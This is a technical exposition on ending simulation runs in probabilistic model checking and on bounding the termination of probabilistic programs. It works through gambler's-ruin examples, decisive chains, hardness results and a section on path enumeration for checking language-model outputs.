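Perfect simulation avoids the question of when to stop by drawing a state directly from a chain's long-run distribution. Conceptually, copies of the system start in every possible state at some time in the past, and the same random numbers drive all of them. When two copies meet, they stay together. If all copies have merged by the present, their common state does not depend on where they started and is an exact sample from the long-run distribution. If they have not, the program starts further back and reuses the random numbers it has already drawn for the later steps.

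The samples contain no truncation error, so an analyst can use ordinary confidence intervals to estimate, say, how often a network is overloaded in the long run. El Rabih, Gorgo and colleagues compared this approach with PRISM's numerical method on long-run properties of large models. Following a copy from every state is impractical in a large model. But if the states have an order that the transitions preserve, the program needs to follow only the highest and lowest copies, because all the others stay between them.

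Daca and colleagues point out that perfect simulation works only for ergodic chains, in which every state can reach every other. Such a chain has no traps, so a run reaches any goal with probability 1. Perfect simulation therefore can't estimate how likely a system is to fail before it shuts down for good, because such a system has at least two possible final outcomes.

### Learned detectors

Visit counting repeats the same work in every run, even if many earlier runs ended in the same trap. Mohagheghi and Salehi use the first tenth of the runs to train a decision tree, which classifies states through a series of yes/no tests on the values of the model's variables. The training examples are states from runs that reached the goal, labelled hopeful, and states in the traps found by visit counting, labelled hopeless. They then use the tree to decide when to stop the remaining runs.

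A tree trained only on states in traps tends to recognise few other hopeless states. In the contract-signing model with 85,376 hopeless states, such a tree identified 17 of them. Mohagheghi and Salehi therefore add other training examples. One version searches backwards from the traps for states whose successors are all hopeless. Another runs simulations from randomly chosen states and labels a state hopeless if no simulation from it reaches the goal.

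These trees can be much faster than visit counting. In one version of the contract-signing model, the time fell from 28 seconds to about 8, and in a large retransmission model it fell from 188 seconds to 37. But a tree can wrongly classify a state as one that cannot reach the goal, and it provides no bound on how often this happens. Such mistakes lower the estimate, as missed exits do in visit counting, but by an unknown amount.

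Mohagheghi and Salehi measured the error by comparing the resulting probabilities with the exact ones. Most results were above 99% of the true value, but the simplest version based on random states gave only 43.9% in one fault-tolerant circuit. Adding more hopeful examples raised this to 99.8%. In another version of the circuit, the improved version reached only 85.7%, so the tree would have understated the risk by about one seventh if the goal were a catastrophe.

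Part of the problem is that the version based on random states can mislabel its examples. If enough simulations from a state all miss the goal, the state's chance of reaching it is probably small. The program then also labels the state's successors hopeless. But a state with a one in a thousand chance of reaching the goal may have one unlikely successor that is certain to reach it.

Two alternatives avoid the tree. One stores the states of confirmed traps in a binary decision diagram and stops a later run only when it enters one of them. This does not generalise to unseen states, so the only errors are those of visit counting, provided the analyst allows for the shared list as described above. The other cuts every run at a length calculated from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the successful training runs. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of successful runs take longer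 than

μ + σ/√ε

steps. In the tests this gave at least 99.6% of the true value. However, the inequality requires the true mean and standard deviation, and the program has only estimates, which may be too low if the training runs include no very late successes.

An analyst can still get a sound bound from a learned detector by checking a sample of its decisions. After training, the analyst fixes the detector, uses it on fresh runs, and randomly picks 1,000 of the runs it stopped. The analyst then continues these runs under visit counting until they reach the goal or a confirmed trap. If none reaches the goal, the upper limit on the share of wrongly stopped runs is 0.0037, from the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, plus the δ for visit counting. Adding this to the upper limit for the runs that reached the goal gives an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching it. The total error probability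 is no larger than the sum of the error probabilities for the two limits.

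## Models with infinitely many states or changing probabilities

In a finite chain, every run reaches the goal or enters a trap with probability 1, so a simulator that recognises traps can end every run. This is no longer true if the chain has infinitely many states, as in a model of a queue with no length limit, or if its probabilities change over time. A run may then go on forever even though the goal remains reachable at every step.

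### When success becomes ever less likely

Suppose a system is either waiting or finished, and a waiting system finishes with probability 1/3 at step 1, 1/9 at step 2, and 1/3^i at step i. A Markov chain needs fixed probabilities for each state, but here the probabilities for the waiting state change at every step. Making the step number part of the state fixes them but produces infinitely many states: waiting at step 1, waiting at step 2, and so on.

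The probability that a run never succeeds is

(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/27) × … ≈ 0.56.

Yet the goal is reachable from every waiting state, so the simulator has no hopeless states to detect. Visit counting also fails, because no waiting state occurs twice. Under either rule, about 56% of runs never end. Removing the step number from the state does not help, because visit counting needs a positive lower bound on p_min, and the success probabilities eventually fall below any such bound.

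An analyst who knows the formula can stop each run after a fixed number of steps, n. The chance of a success after step n is at most the sum of the remaining probabilities, 1/(2 × 3ⁿ), which is below 0.00001 for n = 10.

Other systems are certain to succeed eventually even though their success probabilities shrink towards zero. If the probability of success at step i is 1/(i + 1), the system is still waiting after n steps with probability 1/(n + 1), which approaches 0. When no single step is certain to succeed, eventual success is certain exactly when the success probabilities of all steps add up to infinity. Simulation cannot determine whether they do, because the probabilities may follow a different pattern after the last simulated step.

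### A walk that drifts away

Runs can also escape the goal when the probabilities are fixed. Suppose a gambler wins a dollar with probability 2/3 in each round, loses one otherwise, and stops only when broke. The state is the number of dollars the gambler has, and the "goal" is 0. *Decisive Markov Chains* (Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr, 2007) uses this classic gambler's ruin problem as a counterexample to rules that hold for finite chains.

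Let r be the probability that a gambler with one dollar ever goes broke. The gambler loses the first round with probability 1/3. After a win, the gambler has two dollars and must fall by one dollar twice, which has probability r². So

r = 1/3 + (2/3)r²,

which has the solutions 1/2 and 1. The smaller one is correct, because the chance of going broke within n rounds rises with n but never exceeds 1/2. With m dollars, the probability is (1/2)^m. If the chance of winning a round is some other x above 1/2, it is ((1 − x)/x)^m.

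Here the analyst knows the whole graph, and p_min is 1/3. But the gambler can go broke from any amount, so there is no trap to detect. Half of the runs starting with one dollar drift upwards, gaining a dollar every three rounds on average. The error bound for visit counting still holds, because its proof does not depend on the number of states. With δ = 0.001, at most 0.1% of runs end in a false trap, so at least 49.9% never end.

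A fixed horizon works if the analyst can bound the time to the goal. Gamblers who start with one dollar and go broke do so after three rounds on average, so the L/ε rule gives a horizon of 300 rounds to keep the truncation error below 0.01. The formula based on p_min and the number of states gives no horizon.

Random stopping with weights has finite variance here if p_T is at most about 0.057. Every finite chain has a p_T small enough to make the variance finite, but some infinite chains do not. If the gambler wins each round with probability 1/2, the chance of going broke at exactly round n shrinks only like n^(−1.5), while the weights grow exponentially, so the variance is infinite for every p_T.

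### Decisive chains

Abdulla and colleagues call a chain decisive with respect to a goal if, from every initial state, a run reaches with probability 1 either the goal or a state from which the goal is unreachable. All finite chains are decisive, but the gambler's chain and the 1/3^i chain are not.

A simulator that recognises hopeless states ends a run exactly when it reaches one of these two kinds of state. Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad (2024) prove in *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* that simulation therefore ends with probability 1 if and only if the chain is decisive from its initial state. They add that the average run of a decisive chain can still be long, or even infinite. For example, a gambler in a fair game is certain to go broke, but the average time this takes is infinite. Of gamblers who start with one dollar, about 0.8% are still playing after 10,000 rounds and 0.08%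 after a million.

Decisiveness also makes a numerical method terminate. Abdulla and colleagues take the method from Iyer and Narasimha. It follows all paths from the initial state, one step at a time, and keeps two totals. "Yes" is the probability of the paths that have reached the goal, and "No" is the probability of those that can no longer reach it. The true probability of reaching the goal lies between Yes and 1 − No, and the method stops when these bounds differ by at most ε.

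In the three-state chain of the first section, six steps are enough for ε = 0.01 and give bounds of 0.1660 and 0.1701. For the gambler with one dollar, Yes approaches 1/2 and No stays at 0, so the gap never falls below 1/2. In a decisive chain, Yes and No together approach 1, so the program always stops.

An exact answer may be irrational. Barbot and colleagues give a chain that, if it has not already succeeded, succeeds at step n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). Its probability of ever succeeding is 1 + cos(π√5/2)/π, or about 0.703.

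### Which models are decisive

A chain is decisive if its runs keep returning to some finite set of states, which Abdulla and colleagues call a finite attractor. As long as the goal remains reachable, the run has at least some fixed chance of reaching it on each return, so it cannot miss the goal forever. Lossy channel systems, which model processes that exchange messages over unreliable links, have a finite attractor. Each waiting message disappears with the same probability at every step, so a long queue loses many messages at once and keeps getting short again.

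A chain is also decisive if, for some α > 0, the chance of ever reaching the goal from each state is either 0 or at least α. The gambler's chain does not meet this condition because (1/2)^m becomes arbitrarily small. Petri nets, in which transitions add and remove tokens, meet it if their transitions have constant weights and the goal is upward-closed. A goal is upward-closed if adding tokens to a goal state always gives another goal state. For example, "at least 1,000 requests are waiting" is upward-closed, but "no requests are waiting" is not.

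The same system can therefore be decisive for one goal and not for another. If the goal is for the gambler to own 100 dollars, every run ends with probability 1, because the gambler either gets there or goes broke first. It may thus be easier to simulate the risk that a queue overflows than the risk that a growing reserve runs out.

In *Quantitative coverability for probabilistic well-structured transition systems*, Faure, Finkel and colleagues (2026) identified another decisive class. In these models, which are related to Petri nets, starting from a larger state never lowers the probability of being in an upward-closed set at the next step. One example is the Galton-Watson process, a population model in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring. That number may be unbounded, so a state can have infinitely many successors. The numerical method therefore lists successors only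 until the total probability of the rest is negligible.

Decisiveness guarantees that the exploration ends, but not how long it takes. Faure, Finkel and Ye (2026), in *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness*, derive horizons in advance. They prove that one horizon can serve all initial states exactly when there are a number of steps ℓ and a probability δ > 0 such that, from every state, a run is decided within ℓ steps with probability at least δ. For δ below 1, the horizon

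ℓ × ⌈ln ε / ln(1 − δ)⌉

then leaves at most a share ε of runs undecided. This is the block argument for fixed horizons without the number of states. Suppose every transition in a Petri net has probability at least 0.1 and the goal, where reachable, is at most three steps away. Then δ is 0.001, and the horizon for ε = 0.01 is 13,809 steps.

A longer queue takes longer to clear, so no single horizon works for all lossy channel systems. But the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the initial queue length, so doubling that length adds at most a fixed number of steps.

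### Changing the probabilities so that every run ends

For some chains that are not decisive, Barbot and colleagues simulate a decisive chain instead. They use importance sampling, a technique from the 1950s for estimating the probability of rare events. The simulator draws runs from a chain with altered probabilities and multiplies each run's score by its probability in the original chain divided by its probability in the altered chain. The mean weighted score is then the probability of reaching the goal in the original chain.

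Barbot and colleagues point out that weighted random stopping is a form of importance sampling in which the altered chain has an extra chance of stopping at each step. That method has no guaranteed confidence level because its weights are unbounded, a problem their construction avoids.

It starts from an abstraction, a simpler chain for which the analyst can calculate the probability of reaching the goal. Let u(s) be this probability for the abstract state that corresponds to s. Outside a chosen region around the goal, the expected value of u after one step from s must not exceed u(s). This makes u(s) an upper bound on the true probability of reaching that region. The altered chain multiplies the probability of each transition from s to s′ by u(s′)/u(s). If the new probabilities add up to less than 1, the run stops and scores 0 with the remaining probability.

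For the gambler, the abstraction can be a game with a winning probability of 0.6 instead of 2/3. In this game, the probability of going broke from m dollars is u(m) = (2/3)^m. In the altered chain, the gambler wins each round with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and loses with probability 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2. The run stops with the remaining probability of 1/18, so it lasts at most 18 rounds on average.

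The weight of a run is the product of the ratios u(s)/u(s′) over its steps. The intermediate values cancel, leaving u(1)/u(0) = 2/3 for every run that starts with one dollar and goes broke. Three quarters of the runs in the altered chain go broke, so the mean score is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which is the correct value. The only possible scores are 0 and 2/3, so the analyst can compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of runs that go broke and multiply both ends by 2/3.

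To apply the method, the analyst must assign every state a level, such as the length of a queue. Each level may contain only finitely many states, and a step may lower the level by at most one. The analyst must also prove that, above some level N₀, a step that changes the level raises it with probability at least p⁺, for some p⁺ greater than 1/2. A random walk that moves up with any probability between 1/2 and p⁺ then works as the abstraction for any goal at or below level N₀. If the probability of moving up from states above N₀ also has a positive lower bound, the average run length is finite.

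The simulator still needs a test for states that cannot reach the goal. Simulation cannot replace the proof of the upward drift, because the runs visit only finitely many levels.

### Simulation against exact exploration

Barbot and colleagues tested the method in the tool Cosmos, at 99% confidence and with a one-hour limit per experiment. One of their models is a stack in which each item may disappear or produce more items. Items become less likely to disappear as the stack grows, so the model is not decisive. The probability that the stack ever empties is about 0.516318, and every confidence interval contained this value. Simulation was faster than the numerical method, which came close only when the abstraction's probability of moving up was well chosen.

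A second stack model is decisive, so both methods also work on it without importance sampling. Importance sampling made simulation faster, and the choice of abstraction hardly affected simulation speed. The numerical method was fastest when the abstraction moved up with probability about 0.6, and it became impractical when that probability was far from 0.6. On a much smaller chain with two states per level, the numerical method computed the answer to within 10⁻⁸ in 10 milliseconds, while simulation took 135 seconds to get within 10⁻⁴. Barbot and colleagues suggest using simulation to find a good abstraction and then, if the model is small enough, switching to the numerical method.

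### Cutting off states instead of steps

Another numerical approach keeps only a finite part of the chain and sends every transition that leaves it to a single absorbing state, the sink. A program then solves the finite chain exactly. The probability of reaching the goal in the finite chain is a lower bound on that probability in the original chain, and adding the probability of ending in the sink gives an upper bound. The tool STAMINA truncates infinite-state models this way, leaving out states that a run seems unlikely to reach.

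This works well if few runs leave the explored part. Suppose the sink replaces every state in which the gambler has at least ten dollars, and the gambler starts with one dollar. If the gambler wins each round with probability 1/3, about 0.1% of runs reach the sink, and the bounds on the probability of going broke are 0.999 and 1. If the gambler wins with probability 2/3, just over half of the runs reach the sink, and the bounds are 0.4995 and 1. Keeping more states does not lower this upper bound, because half of the runs eventually leave any finite part.

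In *Introducing Divergence for Infinite Probabilistic Models*, Finkel, Haddad and Ye (2023) solve this problem by bounding the probability that a run still reaches the target after leaving the explored states. A gambler with ten dollars goes broke with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, so only that fraction of the sink's probability counts towards the upper bound, which falls from 1 to 0.5000.

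Their method requires two computable functions. One identifies states that a run is unlikely ever to reach, and the other gives an upper bound on the chance of reaching the goal from each state. The chain is divergent if, for every threshold, both functions are at or above the threshold in only finitely many reachable states. The 1/3^i chain is divergent because its chance of a late success shrinks quickly. Unlike the simulation and path-following methods above, this method does not need a test for whether the goal is still reachable.

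The analyst usually has to find the two functions by hand. Finkel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide divergence for all Petri nets whose transition weights are polynomials in the current state. Such weights are useful for modelling congestion, where a growing backlog makes further growth more likely.

An upper bound on the chance of reaching the goal is also useful in simulation, and is the basis of certificates that bound the risk of failure over unlimited time. The simulator can stop the gambler's run at ten dollars and score it 0. Runs from one dollar then last about 12 rounds on average, and adding 0.001 to the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval accounts for the chance of ruin after a run is stopped.

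## Probabilistic programs that may not terminate

A probabilistic program is ordinary code that can also make random draws. *On the hardness of analyzing probabilistic programs* (Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja, 2018) gives the example of a loop that flips a coin until it lands heads and counts the flips. If heads has probability 1/3, the count is N with probability (2/3)^(N−1) × 1/3. An endless run of tails is possible but has probability 0. Like other probabilistic programs, this loop is a Markov chain whose state is the next line to execute and the values of all variables. The count can grow without limit, so the chain has infinitely many states.

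The termination probability is the probability that a program halts on its own after finitely many steps. If it is below 1, the probabilities of the program's outputs add up to less than 1. Suppose a variable x starts at 5 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at each step. The program returns 0 when x reaches 0 and enters an endless loop when x reaches 10. It returns 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise runs forever.

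### Conditioning on an observation

Many probabilistic languages have an "observe" statement for Bayesian inference. The program describes how data might arise, and the statement records the observed data. Runs that contradict the observation are discarded, and the probabilities of the remaining runs are scaled up to sum to 1.

Failed observations remove probability, as nontermination does, but for a different reason. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) gives failed observations a separate state, because dropping them would make them indistinguishable from nontermination. A definition can also make nontermination an explicit outcome, alongside errors such as division by zero.

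The scaling also requires a decision about runs that never halt. Suppose a program flips a fair coin and loops forever if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the program flips two more fair coins and observes that at least one of them landed heads. The probability that the last coin landed heads depends on whether the scaling counts the runs that loop forever.

If we imagine flipping the last two coins even when the program loops, the three flips have eight equally likely outcomes. In four of them the program never halts, in one the observation fails, and in three the program halts normally. The last coin is heads in two of these three. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues, 2015) excludes only the failed observation, so the probability of halting with heads is 2/7. The language R2 also excludes the runs that never halt, which gives 2/3. Jansen and colleagues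 consider R2's rule meaningful only for programs that halt with probability 1, where the two rules agree.

Restarting the program whenever the observation fails gives 2/7. Each attempt ends with heads in two cases out of eight, with tails in one, hangs in four and restarts in one. Over all attempts, the probabilities are therefore 2/7 for heads, 1/7 for tails and 4/7 for hanging. The journal version, *Conditioning in probabilistic programming* (2018), uses a similar loop to remove observe statements from any program. *Formally Verified Samplers From Probabilistic Programs With Loops and Conditioning* (2022) follows the same rule and includes runs that never halt in the denominator. R2's rule corresponds to replacing each failed observation with an endless loop and counting only the runs that halt.

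Sometimes neither rule gives an answer. Jansen and colleagues describe a loop that flips a coin, observes that it landed tails, and stops only on heads. The only run that satisfies every observation is the endless run of tails, which has probability 0, so both rules divide by zero. If a program loops forever without making any observations, the rule of Jansen and colleagues gives each output probability 0, but R2's rule still divides by zero.

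### Discarding runs that time out

Analysts usually cannot tell whether an unfinished run will ever halt, so they commonly set a time limit and discard runs that exceed it. This resembles R2's rule, but it also discards runs that would have halted later.

Suppose a program flips a fair coin to choose between two loops. The fast loop ends with probability 0.1 at each step and the slow loop with probability 0.001. The program then reports which loop it ran. It halts with probability 1, so the correct probability for the fast loop is 50% under either rule. If we cut runs at 100 steps, almost all fast runs finish, but only 9.5% of slow ones do. Among the runs that finish, the share of fast ones is

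0.99997 / (0.99997 + 0.0952) ≈ 91%.

More runs only make the estimate converge on 91%. Of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 fast and 476 slow ones finish within the step limit, and these alone give a 95% interval of about 90.5% to 92.0%. With a limit of 1,000 steps, fast runs still make up 61% of those that finish, and with 5,000 steps they make up 50.2%.

If a fraction u of all runs time out, discarding them changes the probability of any outcome by at most u. Here 45% of runs time out at 100 steps, so the bias of 41 percentage points is close to the maximum. The three-way count used for fixed horizons includes the possibility that the 4,524 unfinished runs are all slow or all fast, which puts the share of fast runs between 50% and 95%, before allowing for sampling error.

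When a small share of runs time out, conditioning can greatly increase the resulting uncertainty. Suppose that out of 10,000 runs, 9,800 fail the observation, 100 pass it and 100 (1%) time out. If 60 of the runs that pass show the outcome of interest, the estimate from finished runs is 60%. If all the timed-out runs would pass the observation without showing the outcome, the probability is 60/200, or 30%. If all would pass and show it, the probability is 160/200, or 80%. These limits hold under both conditioning rules, before allowing for sampling error.

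### Estimating the termination probability by running the program

Halting is a reachability property, so the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for the runs that halt within the step limit is again a sound lower bound on the termination probability. Suppose we simulate 10,000 runs of the walk between 0 and 10 from the start of this section, each for up to 1,000 steps, and 5,000 of them halt. Then, with 97.5% confidence, the program halts with probability at least 0.490. The upper bound stays at 1 because we don't know whether the other 5,000 runs would eventually halt.

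To lower the upper bound, the analyst has to prove that some of the unfinished runs will never halt. One simple test is whether a run returns to an earlier state without making a random draw in between. If it does, the program must repeat the same steps forever. In this example, every run that reaches 10 passes the test, so the upper bound falls to 0.510. The test cannot detect an endless loop that also increases a counter, because no state ever repeats.

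### How hard the exact questions are

The source code contains every transition probability, so the system is a white box and the impossibility proof for unknown systems does not apply. The difficulty is instead computational. Kaminski and Katoen determined exactly how hard several termination questions are in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015), and Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja later published detailed proofs.

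They use the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies yes/no questions by the phrases "there is" and "for every" that must come before a statement a computer can check. Questions at level Σ⁰₁ need only "there is". The halting problem for ordinary programs is at this level, since a program halts if there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. An algorithm can confirm every "yes" by trying one number after another, but if the answer is "no" it may search forever. Level Σ⁰₂ has "there is" followed by "for every", and level Π⁰₂ has "for every" followed by "there is". A question is complete for a level if it belongs to that level and is at least as hard as every other question there.

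| Question about a probabilistic program | Complete for | What must be true for the answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the termination probability above q? | Σ⁰₁ | There is a number of steps within which the program halts with probability above q |
| Is it below q? | Σ⁰₂ | There is a margin such that, for every number of steps, the probability of having halted stays below q by at least that margin |
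| Is it exactly 1? | Π⁰₂ | For every margin, there is a number of steps within which the probability of halting comes that close to 1 |
| Is it exactly 1 for every input? | Π⁰₂ | The same, for every input and every margin |
| Is the average running time finite? | Σ⁰₂ | There is a limit that the average running time of runs cut at n steps stays below, for every n |
| Is it finite for every input? | Π⁰₃ | For every input, there is such a limit, for every n |

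An algorithm can find lower bounds as close as desired to a program's termination probability by following all paths for more and more steps. No algorithm can confirm every correct upper bound. With a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem, an algorithm could confirm every correct upper bound, but it still could not confirm every case in which a program terminates with probability 1.

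To show that this last question is so hard, Kaminski and colleagues build a probabilistic program around any ordinary program Q. The new program picks a random input, giving every input a positive probability, and runs Q on it. It halts with probability 1 exactly when Q halts on every input. If Q runs forever on even one input, the new program has a positive chance of never halting, but that chance may be too small to notice in a simulation.

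Kaminski and colleagues also considered the variance of a program's result. Even verifying lower bounds on the variance is Σ⁰₂-hard, so no algorithm can confirm every correct lower bound. An analyst who relies on a variance estimate, for example to compute a textbook confidence interval, cannot expect a general algorithm to check that estimate.

These results apply to the class of all programs and do not rule out an easy proof for a particular one. If a program has only finitely many states, an algorithm can calculate its termination probability exactly.

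### A program that halts but takes too long

In the symmetric random walk, a number moves up or down by 1 with equal probability until it reaches 0. This is the fair gambling game from the previous section, which is certain to end but takes infinitely long on average. If the walk starts at 1, the probability that it is still unfinished after n steps is about √(2/(πn)), so making this probability ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps. Kaminski and colleagues start the walk at 10, where about 0.8% of runs are unfinished after a million steps.

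Simulation cannot easily distinguish this walk from one that may never halt. If the probability of moving up is 0.5001 instead of 0.5, the walk has a 0.04% chance of never reaching 0. After a million steps, about 0.10% of its runs are unfinished, compared with 0.08% for the symmetric walk. In 10,000 runs of each, we would expect about ten unfinished runs of the biased walk and eight of the symmetric one.

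The average length of the simulated runs does not converge either. It is about 1,600 steps with a limit of a million steps per run, and about 16,000 with a limit of 100 million.

Two programs that each have a finite average running time can have an infinite average running time when run one after the other. In an example by Kaminski and colleagues, the first program sets a number x to 1 and flips a coin until it lands heads, doubling x at every flip. The second program counts x down to 0. The first program stops after k flips with probability 1/2^k, and the countdown then takes 2^k steps. Every positive integer k therefore adds one step to the average, which makes the average infinite. An analyst who tests the programs separately could easily miss this.

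### Proving that a program halts

A short proof shows that the symmetric walk halts with probability 1. The position x neither rises nor falls on average. If the walk starts at 1, it therefore reaches a given height r before 0 with probability at most 1/r, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. From any position below r, the walk has at least a fixed positive chance of moving straight down to 0, so with probability 1 it eventually reaches 0 or r. Thus it halts with probability at least 1 − 1/r. This holds for every r, so the probability is 1.

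*Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) turns this kind of argument into a general rule. The analyst has to find two functions of the program's state, V and U. V must never rise on average, and U measures the distance to the halting state. For every r, U must have an upper limit over the states where V is at most r, and from each of those states the next random step must reduce U with at least some fixed positive probability. For the symmetric walk, x serves as both functions.

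The rule also covers a walk on a grid, where at each step the program picks one of two coordinates at random and changes it by 1 in a random direction. It halts when both coordinates are 0. Mathematicians have long known that this happens with probability 1, but earlier proof rules of this kind had trouble showing it. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana use the number of steps to the origin as U and

V(x, y) = √(ln(1 + √(x² + y²))).

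This program looks very different in simulation. If both coordinates start at 1, roughly a quarter of the runs are still unfinished after a million steps, and halving that share would take more than ten trillion steps.

Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana also have rules for termination probabilities below 1. To prove an upper bound of p, the analyst finds a set of states that contains the start but no halting state, and shows that the program leaves it with probability at most p. For example, suppose the gambler from the previous section starts with one dollar, wins each round with probability 2/3 and stops only when broke. The function (1/2)^x, where x is the number of dollars, stays the same on average and equals 1 when the gambler is broke. It starts at 1/2, so the program halts with probability at most 1/2. Certificates that bound the chance of failure over unlimited time use the same argument.

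To prove a lower bound, the analyst shows that the program rarely leaves some set of states and that it halts with probability 1 if it stays there. If the set contains all amounts up to nine dollars, the gambler leaves it by reaching ten dollars before going broke with probability 0.5005, so the program halts with probability at least 0.4995. A larger set gives a better bound, but no single set gives the exact value of 1/2, because a gambler who leaves the set may still go broke later. The rule therefore uses a series of sets whose bounds approach the true value. An earlier rule by Chatterjee and colleagues used a single set, and Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana give an example for which that rule, as stated, is incorrect.

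They prove that their rules are complete, meaning that every program in their language with the property has a suitable proof. This does not contradict the hardness results, because the analyst still has to find the functions and check facts of arithmetic that no algorithm can decide in general. The programs may include choices that an adversary makes, as long as each choice has finitely many options. The completeness proof does not cover draws from continuous distributions such as the normal distribution.

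### Bounds from finitely many paths

The path-following method from the previous section can also bound the probabilities of a program's outputs. For the program with the fast and slow loops, all paths of up to 100 steps that report "fast" have a total probability of almost 0.5, and those that report "slow" have 0.048. The remaining 0.452 could belong to either answer, so the probability of "fast" is between 0.5 and 0.952. Following the paths for 5,000 steps narrows this to between 0.5 and 0.503. These bounds are certain and have no sampling error.

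Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani (2013) developed such a method for programs with continuous draws, where a single path covers infinitely many combinations of values. Their tool chooses a finite set of paths that together are very likely. For each path, it finds the drawn values that lead the program along it and bounds their probability. If the chosen paths have a total probability of at least 0.98, the others can change an answer by at most 0.02. They tried it on programs for robot arms and medical decisions, among others. The geometric calculations rely on linear conditions in the program and require a lot of computation when a path contains many draws.

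Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022) extended guaranteed bounds to programs with recursion and conditioning. Their tool divides the range of each random draw into intervals and runs the program on these intervals instead of single numbers. When it stops following recursive calls, it uses bounds on their possible results. In one example, a lost pedestrian walks back and forth at random until reaching home. Two standard sampling methods gave different answers about where the pedestrian had started, and the guaranteed bounds showed which was wrong. The number of interval combinations grows quickly with the number of draws, so the method works best on small programs.

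*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* gives two methods for programs with discrete draws. The simpler one unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and adds the probability of the unfinished runs to every upper bound. This method can bound the probability of an output, but not an average, because the unfinished runs might return arbitrarily large values.

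The other method looks for a proof that the remaining probability shrinks by at least a constant factor with each iteration. For example, the fast loop is still running after n steps with probability 0.9ⁿ, which also bounds its average running time. The tool searches for such a proof automatically by solving a system of polynomial inequalities. It cannot find one for the running time of the symmetric walk, because the share of unfinished runs shrinks more slowly than it would under any constant factor.

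Unrolling also leaves a permanent gap between the bounds when a program may never halt. In the walk between 0 and 10, unfinished runs hold at least half of the probability however far we unroll the loop, so the lower and upper bounds on the probability of returning 0 can only approach 0.5 and 1. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions* does not treat this as a practical problem for statistical models, where nontermination is usually a bug. But to determine whether the program has such a bug, the analyst needs a separate proof that the endless loop never halts.

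### A language model as a Markov chain

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) applies path enumeration to language models. Each state of the chain is the sequence of tokens generated so far. Starting from a given input, the program follows every next token whose probability is at least 0.5% and sends the probability of all other tokens to a sink. Any path whose total probability falls below 0.01% also goes to this sink. A second sink collects sequences that reach the 20-step limit, and a third collects malformed ones. Sequences only get longer, so the chain has no loops and PRISM can calculate its probabilities exactly.

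As with the truncated chains in the previous section, the total probability of the explored outputs that have a given property is a lower bound on the property's probability. Adding the probability of reaching the low-probability and length-limit sinks gives an upper bound. The upper bound excludes the sink for malformed sequences, because no continuation can make a malformed beginning valid.

The main test used a small GPT-2 model that plans the manufacturing steps for a machine part. The version trained on 15% of the data got every plan in its test set right when it always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the lower bound on its probability of producing a valid plan averaged 0.907, compared with 0.974 for the version trained on 70% of the data. The upper bound was 1 in both cases, because all the remaining probability was in the low-probability sink.

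The sinks matter most when the property being checked is a violation. In versions trained on at least 10% of the data, no explored plan put the steps in the wrong order, but Spieker and colleagues point out that the unexplored plans could still contain violations. The upper bound on the probability of a wrongly ordered plan averages 0.155 for the 10% version and 0.026 for the 70% version.

Exploring more paths reduces these bounds slowly. Spieker and colleagues repeatedly expanded the discarded tokens that carried the most probability. After five rounds, the median probability in the low-probability sink had fallen from 0.048 to 0.035 for the version trained on 30% of the data, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the one trained on 1%. Even with much lower thresholds, the version trained on 70% left about 1.9% of the probability unexplored, spread over many unlikely tokens.

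They also tested a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas as text. Its chains had 13,150 states on average, and each took about eight minutes to build. For the 90 prompts with at least one chemically valid output, the complete outputs explored had an average probability of 0.248, and those that were also valid had an average of 0.084.

For outputs this short, ordinary sampling can give a tighter bound on violations. If we sample 1,000 complete plans for one part and none is in the wrong order, the upper Clopper-Pearson limit is 0.0037 at 95% confidence, well below the average of 0.026 from path enumeration. The enumeration bound cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample, but it gets looser as the output gets longer. If 1% of the probability goes to the sinks at every token, 82% is left after 20 tokens but only 0.004% after 1,000, and the upper bound on a violation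 is then almost 1.

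## Choosing a method, running it in a tool and auditing the result

Each method for ending a run depends on some fact about the model, and a method that is fast on one model may never finish on another. An analyst therefore has to start from what they can prove about the model and then consider its size and structure.

### From what is known to a method

Some problems need none of these methods. If the system will be switched off after a fixed number of steps, the property is bounded and can be checked with runs of that length, without truncation error. If the model is small, an exact calculation is usually better than sampling. Visit counting ran out of time on the 41-state chain, which took two seconds to solve exactly. If an operator or attacker chooses some of the actions, the analyst needs a method for Markov decision processes.

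In the remaining cases, the analyst can go down this table and take the first row that fits.

| What the analyst knows | Model | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transition graph, in a form a program can search backwards | Finite, or infinite and decisive; traps of any size | Stop at goal states and hopeless states | It adds no error, and runs need not explore a trap |
| A lower bound on p_min | Finite; small traps, no very rare transitions, fairly short paths | Visit counting | The error is at most δ, but large traps and long paths make it slow |
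| An upper bound on the average time to the goal | Finite or infinite; large traps | Fixed horizon | The size of the traps does not matter |
| An upper bound on the chance of reaching the goal from each state | Infinite; runs drift away from the goal | Stop far from the goal and add the bound | Such runs may never enter a trap |
| How quickly late successes become rare, but no usable horizon | Short paths to the goal | Random stopping with weights | The mean is correct, but the usual intervals are only approximate |
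| None of these | Any | Fixed horizon, lower bound only | Undecided runs might all reach the goal |

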